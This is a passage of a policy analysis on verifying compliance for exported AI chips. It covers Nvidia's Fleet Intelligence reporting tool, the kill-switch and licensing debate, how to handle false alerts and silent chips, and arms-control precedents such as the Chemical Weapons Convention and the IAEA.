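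Legislators were willing to be strict in other parts of the same package. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott cleared on the same day, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress was about to restrict which chips could be exported, while leaving alone those already abroad.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia built its own reporting system while Congress was working on the bill. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their equipment, and emphasised that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology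 or kill switches.

The customer first installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent then sends measurements to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia (2026) lists what it monitors:

- the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speeds, memory, errors and how busy they are
- the server's processor, memory, disk and network use
- the drivers and other software, and the InfiniBand links that connect servers at high speed

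Much of the data the agent collects would belong in a usage log. Figures on load and network traffic might help an analyst guess whether a large training run was under way, though the agent does not collect the model or its training data.

The service also checks whether anyone has altered a GPU's firmware or configuration. According to Nvidia, the GPU sends an attestation of its state to an Nvidia server, which compares it with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100. The agent can read the machine's settings but cannot change them, and Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that outsiders can check it.

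The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia hosts the data and collects anonymous information about faults across all its customers. Judging by Nvidia's public descriptions, BIS has no dashboard of its own. In its announcement, Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which implies that officials see the evidence when they audit someone. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, but the customer can change that, which would affect how far back officials could look.

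The guide also shows why an auditor should ask how a machine's location was determined. Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and a new machine has no zone until a user assigns one, so the zone is only the owner's claim about where the machine is. The software that Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 could do more than this, but the company's announcement does not explain how an auditor would tell a measured location from one the customer typed in.

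On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Presumably it could withhold new chips or support, but the requirement is a company policy that Nvidia can change without asking Congress.

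The rule also misses many of the buyers who worry export officials, such as distributors and shell companies that claim to want servers for their own use, because they are not neoclouds. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, which may help with some of these cases.

### Nvidia's case against an off switch

In August 2025, some policymakers were suggesting kill switches for exported chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia set out its objections that month in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who gained control of it could stop other people's machines. Reber preferred several layers of protection,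 so that no single weakness could shut down a whole system.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the official access made users distrust it. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clipper Chip put users' secrets at risk, while an off switch would threaten their ability to keep working. Much of Reber's argument is also about *secret* backdoors. That objection would not apply if Congress required an off switch that everyone knew about and independent experts had tested, but an attacker could still try to steal the key that operates it.

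The strength of this objection depends on the design. With a remote off switch, someone who stole the command key might stop thousands of chips at once. Renewable licences have no stop command to steal. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unauthorised licences, which would defeat the control but leave the chips running. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to block renewals until the stored licences ran out. The owner would have some time to react, and more if the allowances were generous.

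Reporting software also creates security risks. Attackers could try to break into the agent that runs on every server, and intelligence agencies would be interested in a central service that holds data on the size, condition and perhaps the location of many companies' fleets. But stealing that data would not give anyone a way to stop the chips.

A *wrongful shutdown* can happen without an attacker. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the places its GPUs are used. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips built into a scanner, but hospitals and transport operators also rent computing power from data centres. If a geolock checked 100,000 chips every day and one check in 10,000 wrongly failed, it would stop about ten legitimate chips a day. If one of them was part of a large training run, the whole run might have to pause. Under a reporting-only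 scheme, the same errors would lead to about ten enquiries a day. A designer could reduce the harm by making the geolock wait for several failed checks before stopping a chip, but that would also give a smuggler more time.

Reber also warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A foreign government that runs hospital or army software on American chips has to consider whether Washington might use an off switch in a trade dispute, even if no law has been broken. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it would lose sales if such buyers went elsewhere. Legislators seem to share some of the concern, because the June text requires Commerce to protect US technology leadership and lets it waive the rules for the sake of competitiveness.

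A more practical reason to leave out the switch is that tracking can start sooner. Pings can work with existing chips, but an off switch that a well-funded state could not remove would probably need new hardware. A law that required such a switch would do nothing about most chips now in use.

### Foster's case for a licence

Foster sees the Act as a first step. Infobae, citing his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This revives the idea of boot restrictions from 2025.

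Under the Chip Security Act, a chip diverted to Shanghai would keep working there even if BIS fined the reseller. The argument for an off switch is that a chip that needed a licence to run would be worth less to the buyer from the start. Licensing would also mean less work for BIS, which would otherwise have to pursue each missing chip through several companies in several countries.

Delay strengthens this argument. AI chips work for years, so those that leave the United States without a built-in licence check may still be running in the 2030s. If Congress waits to see whether reports are enough and decides they are not, it may be able to change only the chips Nvidia has yet to sell.

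However, a licence requirement would make every honest buyer depend on a US-approved authority to keep issuing licences, in order to stop a minority of smugglers. Nvidia's objection to single points of control applies to that authority. Licensing would also do little about unregistered or older chips without the licence check, and it would give determined buyers a reason to bypass it. Congress might receive Foster's bill more favourably than his first proposal, since Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

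### Has leaving it out won acceptance?

Supporters of reporting-only chips hope that makers and buyers will accept having to provide evidence more readily than they would accept outside control, but the record so far only modestly supports this.

American industry objected to tracking even without an off switch. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had stated in private talks that they could of course do it. If he is right, the public objection was less about engineering than it appeared. The representatives never put what they said in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

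Eastland reports that Nvidia also led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence package in 2025. That bill would have given American companies the right to buy AI chips before makers could sell them to China, but it would not have controlled chips after sale. Leaving out an off switch therefore does not guarantee Nvidia's support.

Political pressure on Nvidia grew in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned within two weeks, after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US authorities were investigating over chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* notes that Nvidia announced its rule on Fleet Intelligence the day before Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees. Nvidia probably found it easier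 to require a read-only tool than a licence, since it had already built the tool and had always maintained that software of this kind was acceptable. But the company had called the tool optional for almost a year, so the scandal better explains the timing.

Buyers' governments may be more willing to accept tracking than Nvidia feared. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia has good reason to welcome tracking if the alternative is no chips at all. But this is weak evidence about the off switch, because nobody was asking Malaysia to accept one.

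Beijing has been much harder to satisfy. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market, had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Washington had lifted its restrictions on the chip shortly before. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* adds that the regulator demanded documents about a backdoor that could serve as a remote kill switch. Nvidia denied that one existed.

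Chinese regulators were concerned about surveillance as well as shutdown. When Nvidia's location software became public that December, Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that the regulators had asked for clarification because location verification could be used for monitoring. Leaving out an off switch does not address that objection. Some of it may be tactical, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but a government that suspects foreign surveillance would ask much the same questions.

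China's questions about the H20 also show that a maker's denial that its chip has an off switch may not be enough to reassure a buyer, partly because the maker might add a restriction later through a firmware update. Nvidia has published the code for its Fleet Intelligence agent, which runs on the server, so buyers can inspect it. To rule out an off switch, Beijing would also have to inspect the chip and its firmware, and approve each update before installing it.

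## From a missing or suspicious report to a finding of breach

If one of State B's registered chips does not send its daily report, State A may suspect smuggling or a secret training run, but a tripped circuit breaker would look the same. Before issuing a finding, officials must rule out innocent explanations well enough to convince people outside their own government. The notices to BIS that the Chip Security Act may require would likewise only prompt officials to look into a chip, without settling whether anyone had broken the law.

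Four kinds of signal can start an inquiry, and each has innocent causes.

| Signal | What a violator may have done | Innocent causes | A first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Moved the chip to a forbidden country or an undeclared site | Slow or rerouted traffic, a landmark server with the wrong coordinates, a chip away for repair, an outdated register | Ping the chip from other servers and ask for repair records |
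| Forbidden workload | Trained a large model without notice | Heavy customer demand for a finished model, a scientific simulation, a job declared under the wrong heading | Compare network traffic or re-run part of the job |
| Signs of tampering | Changed the firmware or opened the casing | A firmware update that the verifier has not yet listed, a replaced part, a faulty sensor | Compare the maintenance records, then examine the chip |
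| Silence | Disconnected the chip or smuggled it away | A power cut, a network fault, crashed software, a broken chip, a chip in storage | Try again and see whether neighbouring chips are silent too |

Signals of the same kind can differ a lot in strength. If a chip registered in Malaysia replies quickly to a server in Shanghai, that is much stronger evidence that the chip has left Malaysia than a slow reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

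### How many alerts are false

Suppose 0.1% of daily reports fail by accident. This rate is assumed, but the fleet in the running example is about as large as the one Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

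State A gets about 100 false alerts a day from State B's 100,000 chips. If someone moves ten of the chips to an undeclared site and all ten fail their checks, State A gets about 110 alerts that day, of which only 9% are real. It might not notice the increase, because the daily number of false alerts would often vary by ten or more by chance.

Repeating the check greatly reduces false alerts if the errors are independent. The chance that a chip that has not been diverted fails on two given days in a row is one in a million, so among 100,000 chips this happens about once every ten days. Three such failures in a row happen about once every 27 years. The ten diverted chips fail every time. If State A waits for three failures, it has almost no false alerts, but it learns of the diversion two days later than if it had acted on the first failure.

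Most of that benefit comes from the second failure, after which about 99% of alerts are already real. State A could start asking questions then and wait for the third failure before making an accusation. It could also repeat the check hourly instead of daily, but then a single fault that lasted all afternoon would cause three failures.

Many real faults are not independent. A broken chip stays broken, so it fails the third check just as a diverted one would. If 5% of State B's chips broke each year, about 14 a day would permanently stop reporting. Ten diverted chips could easily go unnoticed among them.

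A network fault can also stop a whole site from reporting. If a damaged cable cuts off 5,000 chips for three days, all of them meet the three-failure test for suspicion. State A should treat this as one incident with one probable cause rather than 5,000 separate alerts. State B could use such an outage as cover for removing 50 chips, but those 50 would be the only ones still missing when the site came back online. State B might instead let harmless faults pile up for months, until State A's analysts got used to them.

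### What to do about silence

When a chip stops reporting, the treaty should give its owner a deadline by which to reconnect it, present it to an inspector or account for its loss. Missing that deadline would itself be a breach of the duty to report, so State A would not have to prove what the chip had been computing, which it may have no way of finding out. Treating every missing report as a breach would make power cuts violations, while ignoring missing reports would let an owner cheat by disconnecting the chip.

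How many missing reports State A can tolerate depends on what the agreement forbids. A single chip in the wrong country violates an export ban, but it hardly matters under the treaty in the running example, because even ten chips would need about 800 years to complete a forbidden training run. The site with the damaged cable leaves only 360,000 chip-hours unreported in three days, about 0.5% of the 69 million that such a run takes. But if 20,000 chips sent no reports for five months, they could complete a forbidden run in that time.

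The treaty could therefore set a yearly allowance of unexplained chip-hours, well below what a forbidden run needs. Small faults would use up some of the allowance without causing a dispute. If a disconnected chip later reconnected and had a secure cumulative counter, State B could get some of its allowance back by using the counter to show that the chip had been idle.

### The cost of being wrong

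State A can first respond to an alert from a reporting-only chip by pinging the chip again, which takes almost no effort. If the second ping succeeds, the owner may never hear about the first. State A can therefore follow up on signals too weak to justify interrupting anyone's work.

A geolock that acted on every failed check would be intolerable at this error rate, because a training job on 10,000 chips would lose a chip every two and a half hours on average.

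Without a geolock, though, the ten diverted chips keep computing while State A makes enquiries. This is a minor drawback with ten chips but might not be with 20,000.

False alerts also do more harm as the inquiry goes on. Asking for repair records over a false alert wastes an engineer's morning, but demanding entry to a data centre that does military work could cause a diplomatic row and make State B less willing to cooperate next time.

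### Asking before inspecting

It makes sense to go through the cheap steps first:

1. The verifier's software checks the chip again and looks for a fault that affects its neighbours.
2. Analysts ask the owner, or the owner's government, for an explanation.
3. If the explanation is inadequate, an auditor or inspector visits the site.

In an export case the third step might be a visit by BIS or by the seller.

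The most developed model between states is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. It faces a similar problem because a chemical plant can use much the same equipment for lawful and unlawful work. Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's compliance should, whenever possible, try to resolve the doubt by asking that state about it. The other state has ten days to send enough information to resolve the doubt.

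The doubting state can also ask its question through the treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member states. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the ten-day limit applies again. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can ask for further clarification, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the available data and report on the facts. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all members.

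In the running example, State A might ask about the ten silent chips, and State B might reply within the ten days that they burned out and are in a storeroom. State A could ask for photographs and repair records. But a dead chip cannot sign a challenge, and the photograph could show a labelled replica, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, so State A may want to send someone to the storeroom. The treaty could also require owners to keep dead chips until an inspector has collected them, which would make breakage a much less useful excuse.

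### The challenge inspection

A state can request a *challenge inspection* without first going through all these exchanges. This is a short-notice visit to any place under another member's control, and the inspected state has no right to refuse it. The Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state involved can vote. A treaty between State A and State B alone would have no third parties to vote, so the two would have to agree on an outside panel or do without this safeguard.

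In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* then allows up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site and another 72 to argue over its boundary, so inspectors may wait four and a half days before they get in. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which publishes the American rules for these inspections.

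The timetable is much faster for most facilities a state has already declared. The team must reach the site within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours. Registered data centres would resemble declared facilities, so a chip treaty could use the faster timetable for any site that sends reports. The slower timetable would apply mainly to suspected secret sites, where operators have the most to hide and the delay would give them more time to conceal it.

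While the team waits outside, it records and photographs the vehicles that leave, and may inspect them within agreed limits. But it is not allowed to search people or their private cars. That exemption might be tolerable when the evidence is a tank of nerve agent, but a private car could carry dozens of AI chips. Someone could also carry out a finished model on a drive in their pocket, or send it out over the network.

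The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. Members have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Iraq and Ukraine.

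The threat of an inspection may have discouraged some violations, but nobody can show this from the record. Governments are at least as likely to have found the request too confrontational, or to have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear the suspect. Inspections also face practical obstacles, because by May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points that a team should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas for inspectors. A chip treaty would do better to make visits routine from the start, so that asking for one is not itself an accusation.

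### What inspectors can settle in a data centre

Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They can have each working chip sign a fresh challenge in front of them, which a replica with a copied label could not do. They can also check the electricity meter against the usage logs and trace the cables to see whether fast links connect thousands of chips.

Alerts make these visits much more productive. An inspector who checked 1,000 of State B's 100,000 chips at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten diverted ones. If the inspector has the serial numbers of the ten chips that have stopped reporting, they can ask to see only those.

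It is harder to establish what the chips did last month. By the time inspectors arrive, the operator may have stopped the job and deleted the files. State A still has the signed daily reports, which show that the chips were busy, but State B can say that they were answering customers' questions. Cabling shows only what a site could do. Inspectors might settle the matter by re-running saved work, if State B kept the snapshots and allows it. Interviews may also help. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claims, including claims about how a developer works, and note that both have strong precedents.

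Even a complete inspection covers only one site. Inspectors may find that ten chips are missing without learning where the chips went, or whether the government sold them or a warehouse worker stole them. The treaty might make State B responsible in either case, but other governments will probably judge the two very differently.

The chemical weapons rules would also need changes before inspectors could use them in a data centre. They let the inspected state protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment, logging off its computers and turning off devices that display data. Inspectors can still take samples in a chemical plant under these restrictions, but in a data centre they need to examine the computers themselves. Under the convention, a state that limits access must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. A chip treaty should specify the alternative in advance,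 for example a signed reading from every chip in a room that inspectors may not enter.

The inspectors' final report gives the facts they found and describes how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council, not the inspectors, then considers whether there was a breach.

### Evidence that a state cannot show

A state that asks for a challenge inspection must provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern. This is easy when the concern comes from chip reports. In the running example, both governments receive every report, so State A reveals nothing new to the other government by pointing to ten missing ones.

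Justifying a request is much harder when the suspect chips are unregistered. State A may know about a hidden data centre from intercepted messages or an informant among the builders. If it describes that evidence, State B might close the leak or arrest the informant. If it withholds the evidence, other governments have to take its word, and the request looks more like the abuse the rules warn against. The word "appropriate" leaves State A some discretion over what to disclose, but no member has ever tested how much.

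State A could get around this by using the informant's tip to look for evidence that it can share, such as a commercial satellite photograph of new power lines. The treaty could also give each side a few inspections a year that need no stated reason. State A could then visit the hidden site without explaining why it chose that one, although State B might guess the reason.

Inspections can also expose the host's secrets. Under the chemical weapons rules, the inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing state or the host, but the accusing state can ask to send an observer. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the treaty's confidentiality rules do not bind that observer. Hosts therefore escort the observer and decide where they may go. The host can also refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

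### When better evidence makes agreement harder

Collecting more data from the chips might mean that State A rarely needs an inspector or an informant, but Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 against collecting as much as possible, because the extra data can expose secrets as well as violations. Even a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The state supplying the data also has to worry about what better AI tools will be able to extract from stored reports in ten years.

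Explanations can leak information in the same way. If State B tells State A that 5,000 chips stopped reporting because a substation failed, it clears itself of suspicion but reveals that one substation supplies the whole site, which a hostile government would like to know.

Daley thinks these pressures reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts what it reports, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis also makes each report more revealing, so a technically superior monitoring system could leave the two sides further from agreement.

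As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the other side has collected, kept and disclosed. For example, State B's chips could report to a jointly run office that tells State A only how many chips at each site have been silent for three days. State A would not see the daily pattern of outages but would still learn about the ten missing chips. However, State A would have to trust the office, and Daley concedes that nobody has shown that such filtering works against a determined state. Nobody has measured how much a real stream of chip reports would reveal either, so his warning about a feedback loop is plausible but unproven.

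His historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some ambiguous signals. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

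A chip treaty would have to set similar numbers, such as how many days of silence justify an inspection and how many unexplained chip-hours State A will tolerate. Engineers can calculate how many false alerts each choice would produce. Daley recommends that the two sides test the methods together on agreed evasion scenarios before their negotiating positions harden. Joint tests would make it harder for opponents to cite every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

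## Why arms control has kept monitoring apart from enforcement

In most arms control treaties, the people who collect evidence have no power to punish violations. A reporting-only chip would build the same division into hardware. The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology did not separate the two roles.

### Punishment without a veto

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant and license and inspect the rest. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. A treaty would list the offences, such as seizing one of the authority's plants, and set the penalties in advance. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a decision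 to punish a state, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for nuclear offences.

He worried that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which he thought left too little time for a long debate about what to do. He also expected violations to be easy to recognise, because anyone other than the authority seen doing dangerous work would be breaking the treaty. A chip treaty that lets states run their own data centres would lack this advantage, because training a forbidden model can look much like serving a permitted one. Automatic punishment would therefore fall on innocent states more often.

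On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that inspection bodies could decide matters by majority vote but would not accept the same rule for sanctions. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no treaty followed.

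Moscow might well have refused the Baruch Plan even without its punishment clause. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs until the new system was working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the punishment clause "unrealistic" as soon as they heard it. Gromyko's distinction between inspection and sanctions is stronger evidence that the clause mattered, although a concession is easy to make if you expect the talks to fail.

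### Satellites and a private commission

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one limiting defences against ballistic missiles and the other limiting offensive missiles. Negotiators had looked hard for ways to verify the agreements without entering the other side's territory, according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

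Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each party must use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal". Satellites were the main means, though the text does not mention them. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, explains that the weapons were large and fixed, so satellites could count them well enough. The two sides opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite was due overhead. Each government collected its own evidence and drew its own conclusions.

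Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint American-Soviet body. Article XIII allowed it to discuss ambiguous situations and exchange information that either side volunteered, but gave it no power to rule on complaints or impose penalties. A dissatisfied party could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

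Two of these provisions would suit a chip treaty. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. In a chip treaty, that rule would cover disconnecting chips to stop their reports. The commission's tasks included "unintended interference". If a damaged cable stopped 5,000 of State B's chips from reporting, the two governments could discuss it in a similar commission without either having to accuse the other publicly.

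The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid and helped to solve problems. The US government said at the time that every Soviet activity it had questioned had either stopped or been acceptably explained. Buchheim was not a neutral judge of his own commission, but his government could have complained more loudly if it had wanted to.

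The same arrangement worked much less well in the 1980s. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force who had access to the classified minutes, found little cooperation and much finger-pointing during the Reagan administration. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission a "diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations had been swept. A joint commission can clear up misunderstandings between governments that want to keep a treaty, but it can do very little once one of them no longer wants to.

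### From the inspector to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear programmes of states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out what happens if inspectors find a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states.
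2. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to put matters right at once.
3. The Board reports the violation to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
4. If the state still fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

The members can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

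The IAEA Board makes its finding by majority vote, so no single government can block it, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can then veto sanctions. The IAEA system therefore separates monitoring from enforcement roughly as Gromyko wanted in 1946.

The IAEA's statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, though people often describe this referral as optional. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the procedure clear and automatic "in theory". In practice, the governments on the Board can delay the finding of non-compliance. They can also delay the referral, because the later steps may come together or one after another, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains. In Iran's case, the referral came nearly 15 months after the finding, by the dates in The Express Tribune (2026).

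According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, there had been six cases of non-compliance by 2022. We can't tell from the number alone whether few states cheat, inspectors miss a lot of cheating, or the Board is reluctant to make findings.

The penalties the Board itself can impose mostly withdraw help that the agency or its members gave. A state that built its programme with its own engineers and uranium has little to lose from them. Such penalties might work better for a chip agency, because few countries can make advanced chips and a violator would need more of them. But a ban on new sales would not stop State B from using the chips it already had.

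### The test-ban data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its rules are the closest precedent for a stream of technical reports. Monitoring stations around the world send their readings to an International Data Centre. The treaty requires the centre to process and analyse the readings, then make both the raw data and the results available to every member state. Each state is responsible for how it uses them.

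The centre can report where a tremor happened and how strong it was. Accusing somebody of testing a bomb is a job for governments. A government can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an inspection, using the stations' data or its own technical intelligence, but the treaty's Executive Council has to approve it. (A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.)

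The inspectors report facts, and the Council reviews them. The Conference of all member states can then suspend the violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. The Conference, or the Council in an urgent case, can also take the matter to the United Nations. If the Council thinks a state abused its right to request an inspection, it can penalise that state, for instance by suspending that right.

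State A and State B could not simply copy the rule on sharing raw data. Seismometers record ground movement, which reveals fairly little about the host country, but raw reports from 100,000 chips would reveal much more.

### Why governments keep the decision for themselves

States have accepted some automatic penalties, so reluctance to accept them does not fully explain why monitoring is kept separate from punishment. Under both the IAEA statute and the test-ban treaty, a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote, unless the other members decide that it could not help it. By contrast, members must vote to suspend a state for breaking nuclear rules.

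States seem to accept automatically losing a vote over arrears because arrears are easy to establish and the penalty is small. A chip treaty could apply the same approach to chips that stop reporting. If State B missed the agreed deadline for explaining the silence, it might automatically lose a treaty right, such as the right to request inspections. State B would be far less likely to accept automatic sanctions for an alleged training run.

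A second reason is that inspectors need access and a reputation for neutrality. A host may cooperate more readily with inspectors who only establish facts, and other governments may be more willing to believe them. IAEA and test-ban staff are therefore forbidden to take instructions from any government.

Governments that act as their own inspectors often struggle to convince others. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, recalls that many American allies stopped trusting Washington's evidence after it alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Chayes, UN inspectors were closer to the truth than US intelligence was before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But she also notes that relying on international organisations has caused distrust, because states question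 the organisations' objectivity and competence.

SALT I had no neutral inspectors, so neutrality cannot fully explain why arms control has kept monitoring apart from enforcement. Neutrality matters most when a state has to persuade others to join in sanctions. State A could check the signatures on State B's chip reports itself. But to convince a third country to stop selling chips to State B, it would want a neutral expert to say whether those reports showed a training run.

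Governments also want to weigh how serious a breach is. In *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges*, Ford (2021), a former US assistant secretary of state, points out that treaty law already separates breaches by seriousness, since only a "material breach" releases the other party from its obligations. He adds that a series of small violations can still amount to a major problem. A fixed penalty would be too harsh for ten missing chips or too light for 20,000.

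Governments also weigh their own convenience. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. A yearly allowance of unexplained chip-hours could reduce this problem if exceeding it obliged the parties to meet, but it could not make them act once they had met.

Treaties between equals depend on reciprocity. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can stop complying or leave without approval from an inspector or court. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. But a state can also leave when nobody has cheated. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

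Reciprocity is also a poor remedy when the injured side does not want what the treaty forbids. Roberts gives the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and would not rebuild just because Russia had kept some. State A may have a similar problem. It has the chips to answer State B's forbidden training run with its own, but if it signed the treaty because it thought such runs were dangerous, carrying out that threat would add to the danger.

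### No authority above the great powers

Diplomats may have kept monitoring apart from enforcement out of necessity rather than for the reasons above. If nobody could punish a great power, they would have built the monitoring systems they could get and left enforcement vague.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) supports this view, concluding that enforcement is harder than verification and that weaker states would hesitate to impose sanctions on a great power or use force against it. It also agrees with the expert Patricia Lewis that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. It adds that governments with nuclear weapons are willing to commission technical studies of verification but resist having their officials study the political side. The technical literature on AI chips also neglects the political side.

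SALT I fits this explanation well. Neither superpower could have used force to punish the other without risking nuclear war, so it is hard to see what enforcement powers they could have given their commission.

The lack of any authority above the great powers probably explains why treaties have no automatic punishment for serious breaches. It explains less well why the test-ban treaty leaves accusations to governments. The drafters could have told the treaty's data centre to announce that a particular country had probably tested a bomb, with no penalty attached, and that would not have required a higher authority. Governments also seem to have wanted control over who gets accused.

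This weakens one argument for reporting-only chips. Treaties have long kept monitoring and enforcement apart, but that doesn't show they work better that way. The precedent is still useful to anyone negotiating a new agreement, because it shows what great powers have been willing to sign.

### The exception in Iraq

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave inspectors the unusual power to get rid of what they found. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

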